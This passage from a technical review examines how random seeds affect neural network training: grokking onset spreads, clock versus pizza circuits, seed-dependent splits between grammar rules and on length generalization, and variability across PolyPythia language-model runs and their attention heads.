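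*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, which is not a prime. In ten runs that all grokked, the jump came between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. If the onsets follow a bell curve, this range suggests a coefficient of variation of about 25%. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the selection of training sums and the order of the data. The simple formula does not allow for a spread among runs with identical starting weights unless the data also change a0, λ or A.

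Truong and colleagues report the spread in the fitted constant κ, not in the onset. Among runs of their one-layer transformer with identical settings, the median coefficient of variation was 14%. If nothing else varied, a κ 14% above average would shorten the delay by 12%, and a κ 14% below average would lengthen it by 16%. Across 39 runs that also differed in their settings, the coefficient was 27%.

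The largest spreads come from *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), whose task resembles modular arithmetic only in having a plateau and a jump. Each input string has K possible answers, and a second input, the selector, determines which one is right. The network first learns to give each of the K answers equal probability, so its loss stays near ln K. Much later, it learns to use the selector. The waiting time is the step at which the loss first falls below half of ln K.

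Sahasrabudhe trained three seeds for each of nine combinations of settings. The coefficient of variation of the wait ranged from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%. With 36,000 training examples, the wait averaged 10,867 steps with a standard deviation of 3,349, which gives a coefficient of 31%. The coefficient would be 100% if a run had the same small chance of leaving the plateau at every step, and it is about 15% in the example where only the starting strength varies. The measured values lie between these two, but three runs per combination are too few to estimate any one of them well.

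The plateau in this task does not fit the simple formula closely. During the plateau, successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. They lined up only at the jump, when the similarity rose to about 0.8. This looks more like random wandering than steady growth along one direction. A higher learning rate also made the wait longer, from 2,100 steps at 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002. The formula predicts a shorter wait, because λ is proportional to the learning rate in ordinary gradient descent. In Kataria's modular arithmetic, a higher learning rate made grokking happen earlier, but doubling it cut the time to onset by only about 30%, not by half.

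Measuring the shape of the loss around the plateau isn't enough to predict λ, either. Sahasrabudhe measured a downward curvature of about 0.005 along the direction leading off the plateau. With that curvature and a learning rate of 0.001, ordinary gradient descent would need about 460,000 steps for a tenfold increase in strength, far longer than the actual waits. The networks used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight, so the true growth rate can be very different.

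### Why the percentages are not directly comparable

These studies differ in what they time, which runs they count, and what the seed changes.

| Study | Quantity measured | Runs that never make the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Kataria | Steps from the start until 95% test accuracy | The average leaves out the failed run |
| Ootani | Epoch of the jump in test accuracy | None in this set of ten |
| Truong and colleagues | Fitted rate at which the weights shrink | No rate between memorization and grokking to fit |
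| Sahasrabudhe | Steps from the start until the loss halves | The table leaves out the whole combination of settings |

The coefficient of variation depends on the step from which the researcher starts counting. Suppose that every run memorizes its training sums at step 500, and that the runs grok at step 1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of 200 steps. The coefficient of variation is 13% when counted from the start of training and 20% when counted from memorization.

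Sahasrabudhe's table covers only combinations in which all three seeds grokked within 50,000 steps. Combinations in which a seed hadn't grokked by then probably have the widest spreads, so the median spread of 31% is likely too low. The median also mixes different learning rates and data sizes. The gap between 31% and Kataria's 8% therefore doesn't show that the seed matters four times as much in Sahasrabudhe's task.

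The seed changes the starting weights in Kataria's study but not in Ootani's. The studies also differ in task, network and threshold, so comparing the two percentages can't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

The effects of the seed and the settings are easier to compare within a single study. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the share of sums used for training brought grokking forward by a factor of about four, and doubling the network's width brought it forward by a factor of about 1.2. Kataria estimates that the random starting weights account for only 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of onset across all combinations. That share is small partly because the settings varied so widely; among runs with identical settings, the seed and the hardware account for all the variation.

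### When some runs never grok

Near the limit of the settings where training succeeds, the seed can affect whether a run groks at all. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained an image network on 16×16 grids from the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism in which each cell points up or down. The network had to decide whether a grid came from the ordered phase, where most cells align, or from the disordered one. They induced grokking by multiplying the starting weights by a constant. One seed persistently failed to grok at the larger multipliers, while every seed reached 100% accuracy in their experiments on modular addition. The appendix lists ten seeds for the Ising task and five for addition, but the main text reverses these numbers, so the failure rate could be one in ten or one in five.

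Ootani counted failures across many more runs, treating a run as grokking if its best test accuracy reached 70%. With a weight decay of 0.1, 86 of 100 runs grokked on an ordinary processor. With a weight decay of 0.01, about a quarter of 300 runs did, and with a weight decay of 1, none of ten did. Any reported share of runs that grok therefore applies only to the settings used.

Ootani then repeated the 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. The number of runs that grokked barely changed, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. But 49 runs had a different outcome, with 21 grokking only with one thread and 28 only with four. Similarly, at a weight decay of 0.1, moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the number that grokked went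 from 86 to 85.

Ootani presents these shares, 16% and 19%, as similar, but they differ more when each is compared with the disagreement expected if the seed had no influence. At the success rates in the first comparison, two independent draws would disagree for about 115 of the 300 runs. Only 49 disagreed, so the selection of sums and the order of the data help determine which runs grok. In the second comparison, independent draws would disagree for about 25 of 100 runs, not far above the observed 19. At that weight decay, a seed's failure on one machine is a weak predictor of its failure on another.

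The small test set may add to these changes. In the weight-decay experiment, Ootani trained on 80% of the 100 possible sums, which leaves 20 for testing. If the other experiments did the same, each test sum is worth five percentage points, and one more correct answer can take a run from 65% to the 70% threshold. But this can't explain the larger changes, such as one seed's best accuracy going from 80% to 0% and another's from 25% to 100%.

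### Which frequencies a network uses

A network can use any frequency from 1 to p − 1. Frequencies k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 29 different choices when p = 59. The three main circles in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks have frequencies 17, 3 and 44.

The task doesn't favour these three frequencies. Multiplying every number by the same constant modulo 59 leaves every correct sum correct but turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another. So if the starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every number and the training sums are chosen at random, all 29 frequencies are equally likely over many seeds. Two such runs would use the same set of frequencies at most 1 time in 29, unless they used all of them. If every seed uses the same training sums, those sums could favour some frequencies in every run.

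This conclusion comes from the symmetry of the task, not from counting frequencies in retrained networks. It implies that retrained networks can all form circles and still store the numbers differently. A probe for the frequency-17 circle would find it in one run but might find nothing in the next, because that run could use frequencies 5, 11 and 20 instead.

### Clock and pizza circuits

Two networks with the same frequencies can also compute the sum differently. Zhong and colleagues describe two circuits, which they call the clock and the pizza. A clock circuit adds the angles of the two numbers. For each possible answer c, it produces a score of

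cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is highest when c is the correct sum. A pizza circuit instead averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from where the midpoint lies. Its score has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor makes the pizza circuit less reliable when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to determine. With p = 59 and frequency k = 17, the factor falls to about 0.03 for two numbers that are 26 apart. For the same pair, it is 0.53 on the circle with frequency 3 and 0.34 on the one with frequency 44, so other circles can compensate where one is unreliable. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

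"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes the circuits mainly by whether the network's score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. Its measure is near 0 when the score depends strongly on the difference and near 1 when it doesn't. The typical pizza network measured 0.17 and the typical clock network 0.85. For single circles isolated from the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

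These two networks differ because of their architecture. The clock circuit has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The clock network had ordinary attention, while the pizza network had constant attention, which gives each position a fixed weight whatever the input. Zhong and colleagues also found sharp changes between the two circuits as they varied the network's width and the strength of attention.

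They report that changing the starting weights can also lead to different algorithms, even with the same training sums. So the seed may have an effect, but comparing their two typical networks doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require training one architecture repeatedly with different seeds and otherwise fixed settings, preferably near a point where the circuit changes. The permutation experiments are a cleaner example because the order of the data alone could determine which of two algorithms the network learned.

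Settings can also determine whether a network forms circles and how much its representations vary between seeds. Ootani's very small network did not arrange its digits in the usual circle, even though many runs learned to add. In the Ising task, with small starting weights, nearly all the final-layer neurons in every seed tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring cells disagree. With large starting weights, neurons in three of the seeds clearly deviated from this and tracked the balance of up and down cells instead.

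*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Neurons with the same frequency form a group that favours regularly spaced answers. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, a group with frequency 15 repeats its response about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. This group probably corresponds to the circle that Zhong and colleagues list as 44, since 59 − 44 = 15. Each group leaves several candidates, and combining groups with different spacings singles out one answer. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. On this account, runs with different frequencies and circuits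 use variations of one method, but anyone reading or editing the activations still has to find the frequencies and directions for each run.

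## Grammar rules and length generalization: seeds that split into two groups

Clock and pizza networks compute sums differently but give the same answers. In other tasks, runs that differ only in seed agree on every familiar kind of question but give opposite answers to a new kind. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found this split in small language models trained on English grammar. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found similar splits in counting, addition and multiple-choice questions. Both studies usually used 50 or more runs per setting, enough to show whether the results form one group or two. They measured the networks' outputs but did not probe for a world state.

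### Two rules for forming a question

In the main task of Qin and colleagues, a network turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front. The tree rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. To apply it, a network has to work out how the clauses nest, which linguists draw as a tree. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

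| Statement | Tree rule | Word-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

In the first statement, the main auxiliary is also the first, so both rules produce the same question. In the second, the clause "who doesn't sing" puts another auxiliary before the main one, so the rules produce different questions. Every question in the training data was of the first kind, so a network could get all of them right with either rule. Qin and colleagues tested the networks on statements of the second kind, where the tree rule scores 100% and the word-order rule scores 0%.

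Seeds also made a large difference in older networks. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks that differed only in starting weights and data order. With one design, accuracy on the first word of new questions ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds.

### How the other training sentences favour a rule

The networks also learned to repeat statements unchanged. Copying does not require choosing an auxiliary, so these statements included both right-branching ones, with any extra clause at the end (like the first example above), and centre-embedded ones, with a clause between the main subject and its verb (like the second).

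The networks trained on every word of the text, including the statements. In a right-branching statement, the auxiliary directly follows its subject, so a network can predict it from neighbouring words. In a centre-embedded statement, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its auxiliary, so the network has to retain the main subject while it processes another verb. This is easier if it tracks how the clauses nest.

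Qin and colleagues trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, using 50 seeds for each data mix. Every run scored 100% on new questions of the kind seen in training. None of the 50 runs learned the tree rule when the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

They then made five datasets, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements, and varied the share of right-branching statements from 0% to 99%. Runs usually learned the tree rule when centre-embedded statements dominated and the word-order rule when right-branching ones did. Between these extremes, both outcomes occurred. With 10% right-branching statements, for example, the runs that settled formed two groups, one near 100% and one near 0%.

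Making just 1% of the copied statements right-branching sharply lowered the median accuracy. Networks consistently scored 0% when 99% of the statements were right-branching, but about 25%, the level of random guessing, when all of them were, having learned neither rule.

### Runs that settle and runs that keep changing

Some runs never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on the test questions kept rising and falling, while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this at checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, using the average change from one checkpoint to the next:

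total variation = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

A full run has about 150 such intervals. If accuracy rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the total variation is 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. If it moves by 20 points at every checkpoint, the total variation is 20 points, even if the run ends at 100%.

In all five mixes, the stable runs ended at about 100% or 0%. Mixed data also left more runs unstable. When Qin and colleagues included the unstable runs, the two groups were much less distinct, because a run that is still changing can end at almost any score. They found the same pattern in a second task, where the network changes a verb from past to present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb becomes "smiles" if it agrees with its subject and "smile" if it agrees with the nearest noun.

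Stability and extreme scores are linked partly because accuracy near 0% or 100% can vary less. But stable runs can also end with intermediate scores. When the copied statements had fewer than five distinct sentence trees among them, training was stable but the networks did not learn a general rule. Networks trained on a single tree applied the tree rule to similar sentences and guessed on very different ones.

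These changes also make onset harder to define. In one set of runs on the original version of the data, every network followed the word-order rule when its training loss levelled off, and accuracy on the test questions rose only later. Many runs then lost some of the gain. A run that first passed 90% at step 100,000 could be back near 0% by step 200,000, so the usual definition would assign an onset to a rule that the final network does not follow.

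### Why mixed data makes the outcome random

An invented model shows how data can make a predictable outcome random. Suppose the data favours the tree rule by an amount b, and the seed adds a random amount c, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The run learns the tree rule if b + c is above 0.

| Data's preference for the tree rule, b | Runs that learn the tree rule | Runs with b + c between −0.5 and 0.5 |
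|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 84% | 24% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The random amount has the same spread in every row. It rarely matters when the data strongly favours one rule, but it decides the outcome when the data favours neither. If runs with a total close to 0 are the ones that keep changing, the model also explains why mixed data leaves more runs unstable. The model is a simplification because it treats the choice as a single event, whereas many real runs switch back and forth between rules.

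*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found more direct evidence of competition. The researchers removed parts of trained networks and found, for each rule, smaller networks inside that followed it. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the word-order rule, the full network soon scored 0% on the tree rule. Their method still found smaller networks that scored higher on the tree rule, but these did badly on familiar questions, so they weren't working versions of it.

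The variety of the data matters as well as the mix. Qin and colleagues trained networks on copied statements that were all centre-embedded and varied the number of distinct sentence trees:

| Distinct trees | Training | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Varies between seeds |
| At least 50 | Stable | Tree rule |

Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and trained for 600,000 steps. Some of their runs learned the word-order rule even when every copied statement was centre-embedded. The researchers suggest that their data may not have been varied enough, but they didn't test this. A dataset can therefore strongly favour one rule without every run learning it.

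Both studies varied the starting weights and the data order together in these runs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a related task with brackets to separate the two. Their training sequences fit both the rule that brackets nest properly and the rule that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. For each combination of settings, they trained networks with five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Changing only the weights had a similar effect on which rule the networks followed as changing only the data order, and in some cases such changes shifted accuracy on the test sequences by more than 90 points.

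### When the average describes no run

If 40% of runs score 100 and the rest score 0, the mean is 40, but no run scores near 40. The median is 0, because more than half of the runs fail. If 60% of runs succeed instead, the mean rises to 60 and the median to 100.

Here is the same example over four invented model sizes:

| Size | Successful runs | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
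| 2 | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 90% | 90 | 100 |

The chance of success rises gradually, but someone looking at the median would conclude that the ability appears at size 3. Training only one model per size would be even less reliable. The four scores would have a 68% chance of showing a single jump from 0 to 100, which could come at size 2, 3 or 4. They would have a 28% chance of falling at least once as the models got larger, and a 4% chance of not changing at all.

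This matters for the debate over emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Some researchers think models need that size to learn the ability. Others think strict scoring creates the jump by hiding gradual progress. Zhao and colleagues propose that individual runs really split into successes and failures, while the probability of success rises gradually with size.

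The mean can describe a typical run when the seeds form a single group. In the question task with 90% centre-embedded statements, three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Six-layer networks mostly scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so an average of 70% for them would not describe a typical run.

### Counting and adding beyond the training length

Zhao and colleagues tested their proposal on two tasks that networks can learn from scratch with little compute. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and lists every number from the first to the second. They trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on sequences of 60. In the addition task, the network writes the digits of a sum in reverse order, with extra markers to help it align the digits. They trained it on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested it on numbers of 40 digits. They varied the width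 and depth of the networks separately, using 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition.

The smallest addition networks never succeeded on the longer sums. Once the networks had at least two attention heads per layer, or at least three layers, the seeds suddenly split into two groups, with some doing well and others still failing. As the networks got larger, the most common score eventually jumped from low to high, but the mean and the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy changed more gradually. The main exception to this gradual change was the step from two layers to three, where the successful group first appeared.

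So the task does seem to have a minimum network size, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. Between those two sizes, a single failed run does not show that the network is too small. The counting task also has a minimum depth. One-layer networks were nearly perfect at the training length, but every seed failed on longer sequences, however wide the network.

The mean can change because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better:

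mean = q · S + (1 − q) · F

Here q is the share of successful runs, S is their average score and F is the average score of the failed ones. Suppose F is 0, q falls from 80% to 50% and S rises from 80 to 90. The mean then falls from 64 to 45, even though the successful runs have improved. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the counting task. As they made four-layer networks wider, the mean first fell, because runs became less likely to succeed, and then rose. The average among runs above 50% accuracy kept rising throughout.

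They also plotted how the score changes with size for each seed number. One seed gave a nearly steady improvement in the counting task and another a sudden jump. They chose these two seeds as the most extreme cases, so the curves show what can happen but not what is typical. Sharing a seed number also doesn't make models of different sizes comparable, because their starting weights are still unrelated.

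### Checking whether strict scoring creates the two groups

A sequence counts as correct only if the network gets all of it right, as in Guo and Liu's cellular automaton experiments. This scoring can exaggerate small differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a network with 95% accuracy per digit scores 13% on 40-digit answers, and one with 99.5% accuracy scores 82%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also used the loss, which changes gradually with the probability the network gives to each correct token. For every sequence, they took the highest loss on any token and then averaged these values:

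error = average over sequences of (highest token loss in the sequence)

They used the highest loss because one bad token makes the whole answer wrong, and averaging could hide it. The addition runs still formed two groups at the sizes where accuracy had split most clearly, so although strict scoring can exaggerate the split, it does not explain all of it. The evidence for two groups is weaker in the counting task, where the failed runs were more spread out.

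### Resetting part of a pretrained model

Zhao and colleagues did not repeat all of training for larger language models because, they said, it would require too much compute. One addition run took up to six hours on a single graphics card, so 200 seeds at one size could take 1,200 hours. Pretraining a large language model 80 times would require far more compute.

Instead, they started from Qwen2.5 models already trained on large amounts of text. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further. The training data was a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. They report 80 resets for each mix.

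| Share of MMLU in the data | Results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Scores near 0% are below the 25% expected from guessing because these models did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. The 10% threshold therefore mainly separates runs that relearned the answer format from those that did not. A model in the higher group might still be guessing, although models that scored well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge.

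Loss on the MMLU questions also fell into more than one group at 10%, a result that a single-peaked distribution was unlikely to produce (p < 0.001). But the general training loss formed one smooth group, so runs can perform almost the same on ordinary text prediction and still differ sharply on a particular ability.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above 25% in every run at the 10% mix, but its runs also split into groups when the data contained less MMLU. The main text reports 80 resets for this model, but an appendix lists 20 per mix. The difference matters for detecting rare failures, because if 5% of resets failed, all 20 runs would succeed 36% of the time, while all 80 would succeed less than 2% of the time.

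These resets only partly substitute for different seeds, because all the runs for a model start with the same pretrained weights, and whatever they already represent, in the layers that were not reset. The experiment shows how much chance affects relearning an ability, but not how often full pretraining would produce it. Results could vary more with full retraining, because every layer would start differently, or less, because the model would see much more data. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided this shortcut by testing random emergence on checkpoints from fully retrained Pythia models.

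### From behaviour to internal state

As with the stuck runs on cellular automata, the failed runs here may still represent part of the underlying state. A network that fails to count 60 numbers may track its place correctly up to 30, and a network that follows the word-order rule may represent the sentence's tree without using it to form questions. Successful runs may also differ internally, as in permutation tracking, where networks learned two algorithms for the same task.

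Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked inside 79 networks trained on the question task, which differed essentially only in seed. In 59 of them, they found at least one attention head in the first three layers that reliably attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. They identified these heads using only familiar sentences, then checked whether the networks favoured the tree rule on new ones. Their reported rates imply roughly these counts:

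| | Favours the tree rule | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has such a head | 45 | 14 |
| Has no such head | 8 | 12 |

About 76% of the networks with such a head favoured the tree rule, compared with 40% of those without one. The head therefore helps predict which rule a network favours, but far from perfectly. Predicting the tree rule for every network would already be right about 67% of the time.

One reason for the errors may be that the main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also pass the test, even though this behavior fits the word-order rule. The heads also don't seem to be necessary for either rule. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the heads' attention with an even or average pattern, accuracy on the new questions changed by less than one percentage point on average.

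Researchers could test the internal difference more directly by training a probe to identify the main auxiliary in statements where another auxiliary comes first, then comparing its accuracy in the two groups of runs and in untrained networks. If the probe were equally accurate in both groups, and clearly more accurate than in the untrained networks, the seed would be affecting how the networks use the sentence's structure rather than whether they represent it.

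## Pythia and other text models trained from several seeds

Resetting a few layers of a pretrained model leaves most of what it has learned in place, so retraining the whole model is a fuller test of how much the seed matters. Researchers have done this for the smaller Pythia language models, with ten seeds each. The studies in this section follow linguistic features, attention heads and correct answers through training, and provide only indirect evidence about world state, such as where an object in a story is now. Most of these appear at nearly the same step in every run, but the ability to copy a string appears at different steps in different runs, and some small models never acquire it.

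### Fifty complete runs

PolyPythias, a collection by van der Wal and colleagues, contains models of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), with ten runs at each size, including the original Pythia run. Every run lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, so each model trains on about 300 billion tokens of English. The fifty runs have 154 checkpoints each, or 7,700 in total.

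The release also lists six extra 160M-parameter models, of which three change only the data and three change only the starting weights. The published comparisons vary both at once, so the effect of each alone has not yet been measured.

On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two runs at 410M. Their individual answers differed more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, using a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

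kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. If two runs chose each of four options equally often, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5%. Two runs can therefore have the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

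Agreement between seeds was highest, at about 0.7, near step 1,000, when accuracy was only starting to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the models have learned the same thing.

### What probes recover in every seed

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained linear probes for seven linguistic tasks. The probes labelled parts of speech, grammatical relations, names, word meanings, sentiment, topics and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe reads a mixture of all L layers,

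h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

where h₁ to h_L are a token's activations at each layer, and the probe learns the weights α along with everything else. A penalty on complicated probes makes it harder for a probe to succeed on random activations.

At every size, the scores began to improve near step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. The smallest models later lost some of their gains. The curves were similar across seeds, so whether and when these features formed varied little from seed to seed.

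The scores are less informative about how each run stores a feature. If one run stores grammatical relations in layer 3 and another in layer 4, the probe can give more weight to the right layer in each and score equally well on both. The researchers also measured how far the probe's directions turned from one checkpoint to the next, which fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. But this compares a run with its own earlier state, so it doesn't show whether two seeds store a feature along similar directions.

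Coreference comes closest to world state. In "Ana put the key in the drawer and later moved it to her bag", a coreference probe has to connect "it" with "the key". World state would also include the key's current location, in the bag. A network could represent the coreference link without representing the location, so consistent coreference scores across seeds don't establish that every run tracks where the key is.

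### Runs that went wrong

To find outliers, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's final accuracy on four tasks with the average for its size, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations away. They flagged two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which were also the only runs whose training loss had sudden spikes.

The rule works for isolated failures but can miss common ones. If one run in ten scores 0 and the others score 100, the failed run is three standard deviations from the mean. If three runs score 0, each is only 1.5 standard deviations away, and the rule flags none of them. It could miss the kind of split between seeds that occurred in the grammar experiments.

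A second method, the hidden Markov model that Hu and colleagues fitted to weight statistics in modular arithmetic, doesn't have this weakness and led to the same two runs. The model had five states, numbered 0 to 4, and most runs passed through them in order. The two outliers entered state 2 early, never made the usual move to state 3, and later went back to an earlier state. They left the usual route long before their accuracy fell. The method was still of limited use as an early warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

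For each size, the table gives the same model's average step for each transition, in thousands, and the spread between seeds. The figures for 410M exclude the two outliers.

| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
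| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Up to 160M parameters, the coefficient of variation is at most about 14%. At 410M, it is above 100% for the first transition, even among the eight runs that trained normally. A few late runs could produce this much variation. For example, if six runs made the transition at step 6,000 and two at step 54,000, the average would be 18,000 and the standard deviation about 22,000. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the cause open. These states summarize the weights and need not correspond to anything the network represents, so irregular transitions don't imply that linguistic features also appeared irregularly.

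Three of the eight runs in *Through the Looking Glass* did not converge, so two failures in fifty is not a general rate for language models. The study also found that a collapsed model looked easier to interpret, so a researcher who chose the run with the clearest internal structure might choose one that had failed to learn.

### A copying task that some runs never learn

Baherwani and colleagues used the same fifty runs to study when particular abilities appear. In their main task, the model reads a string, then reads it again without its last token, and must supply that token. For example, the answer after "1 … 9 1 … 8" is 9.

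A run has learned the task if the correct token is its most probable prediction at the final checkpoint. The onset is the first checkpoint where this is true. Baherwani and colleagues found it by binary search, which repeatedly tests a checkpoint near the middle and keeps the half of training that must contain the onset. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. If a run fails at step 11,000 and succeeds at step 12,000, they record the midpoint, 11,500, as the onset.

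Binary search works only if a run that has learned the task never loses it. Suppose a model answers correctly from step 20,000 to 30,000, fails until step 80,000 and then succeeds for good. The search would start near step 66,000, where the model fails, and then test only later checkpoints. It would report an onset of about 80,000 and miss the earlier success. The researchers checked that such reversals did not occur in their tasks, but the method would have failed on the grammar runs that kept switching between rules.

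All ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M learned to copy the string. At smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it. Successful runs of the same size started copying at different points in training, and larger models started earlier on average. If these averages include only successful runs, they understate the advantage of larger models, because they leave out the smaller models that never learned.

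These results come from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings on the 410M models, only seven of the ten runs copied all of them, so the finding that all ten runs learned to copy holds for the main prompt but not for every string. The onset also differed between strings within the same run, so the onset measured with one prompt depends partly on the choice of string.

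They tested three more tasks in the same way. The first was to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, such as adding "tion" after "atten", which even small models learned rather early. The second was to continue a numbered list. The third was indirect object identification, in which the text mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Models about the size of GPT-2 small (124M) often failed to learn this with most seeds.

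A model can solve indirect object identification by choosing the name that has appeared only once, without representing who gave something to whom. So although the task resembles tracking a situation, a model that learns it late does not necessarily form a record of the situation late.

### Moving a later attention pattern into an earlier checkpoint

In all four tasks, the probability of the correct token jumped within a short stretch of training. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head's output at each position is

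output = S · V

where V holds the information available at each token and S is the attention pattern, which determines how much the head takes from each one.

The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, S′. They then ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with S′ and leaving everything else unchanged, so that the head's output became S′ · V. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, repeated the test for each head, and selected the 16 heads with the largest effect. They excluded heads that had only become more focused on the first token of the text.

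Replacing the attention patterns of these heads together recovered most of the jump. The earlier network could therefore already produce the right answer if it attended to the right tokens. In the copying task, one of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, but neither was enough alone.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude from this that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. The test supports this, but it doesn't completely isolate attention. A head's attention pattern depends on activations from earlier layers, so a pattern from the later checkpoint also reflects anything those layers have just learned. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used for the test, which biases the test towards success. Patching 16 random heads would give a useful baseline.

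Even within one run, the network doesn't seem to have a single fixed set of heads for copying, since the important heads only partly overlapped across prompts. Within a 410M run, the sets of important heads for two different strings shared 23% of their combined members on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This overlap ranged from 7% in one seed to 46% in another.

### Tasks with a known attention pattern

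Because nobody knows in advance where a head should attend in ordinary text, Baherwani and colleagues designed two tasks in which they did know. In the linear map task, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The positions of these three bits stay fixed for each output throughout a run, so the model has to learn which positions matter.

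A one-layer transformer learned this in jumps separated by long plateaus. At one jump, the loss on a single output bit fell while two heads shifted from attending evenly to concentrating on the relevant inputs. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times, so the randomness appeared within runs as well as between them.

The task was hardest when about half of the input bits mattered, likely in part because there are more possible sets of bits of that size. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16, but only 560 ways to choose 3 and one way to choose all 16. The number of choices can't be the whole explanation, though. There are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32, yet with 32 input bits, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless only one bit or all of them mattered.

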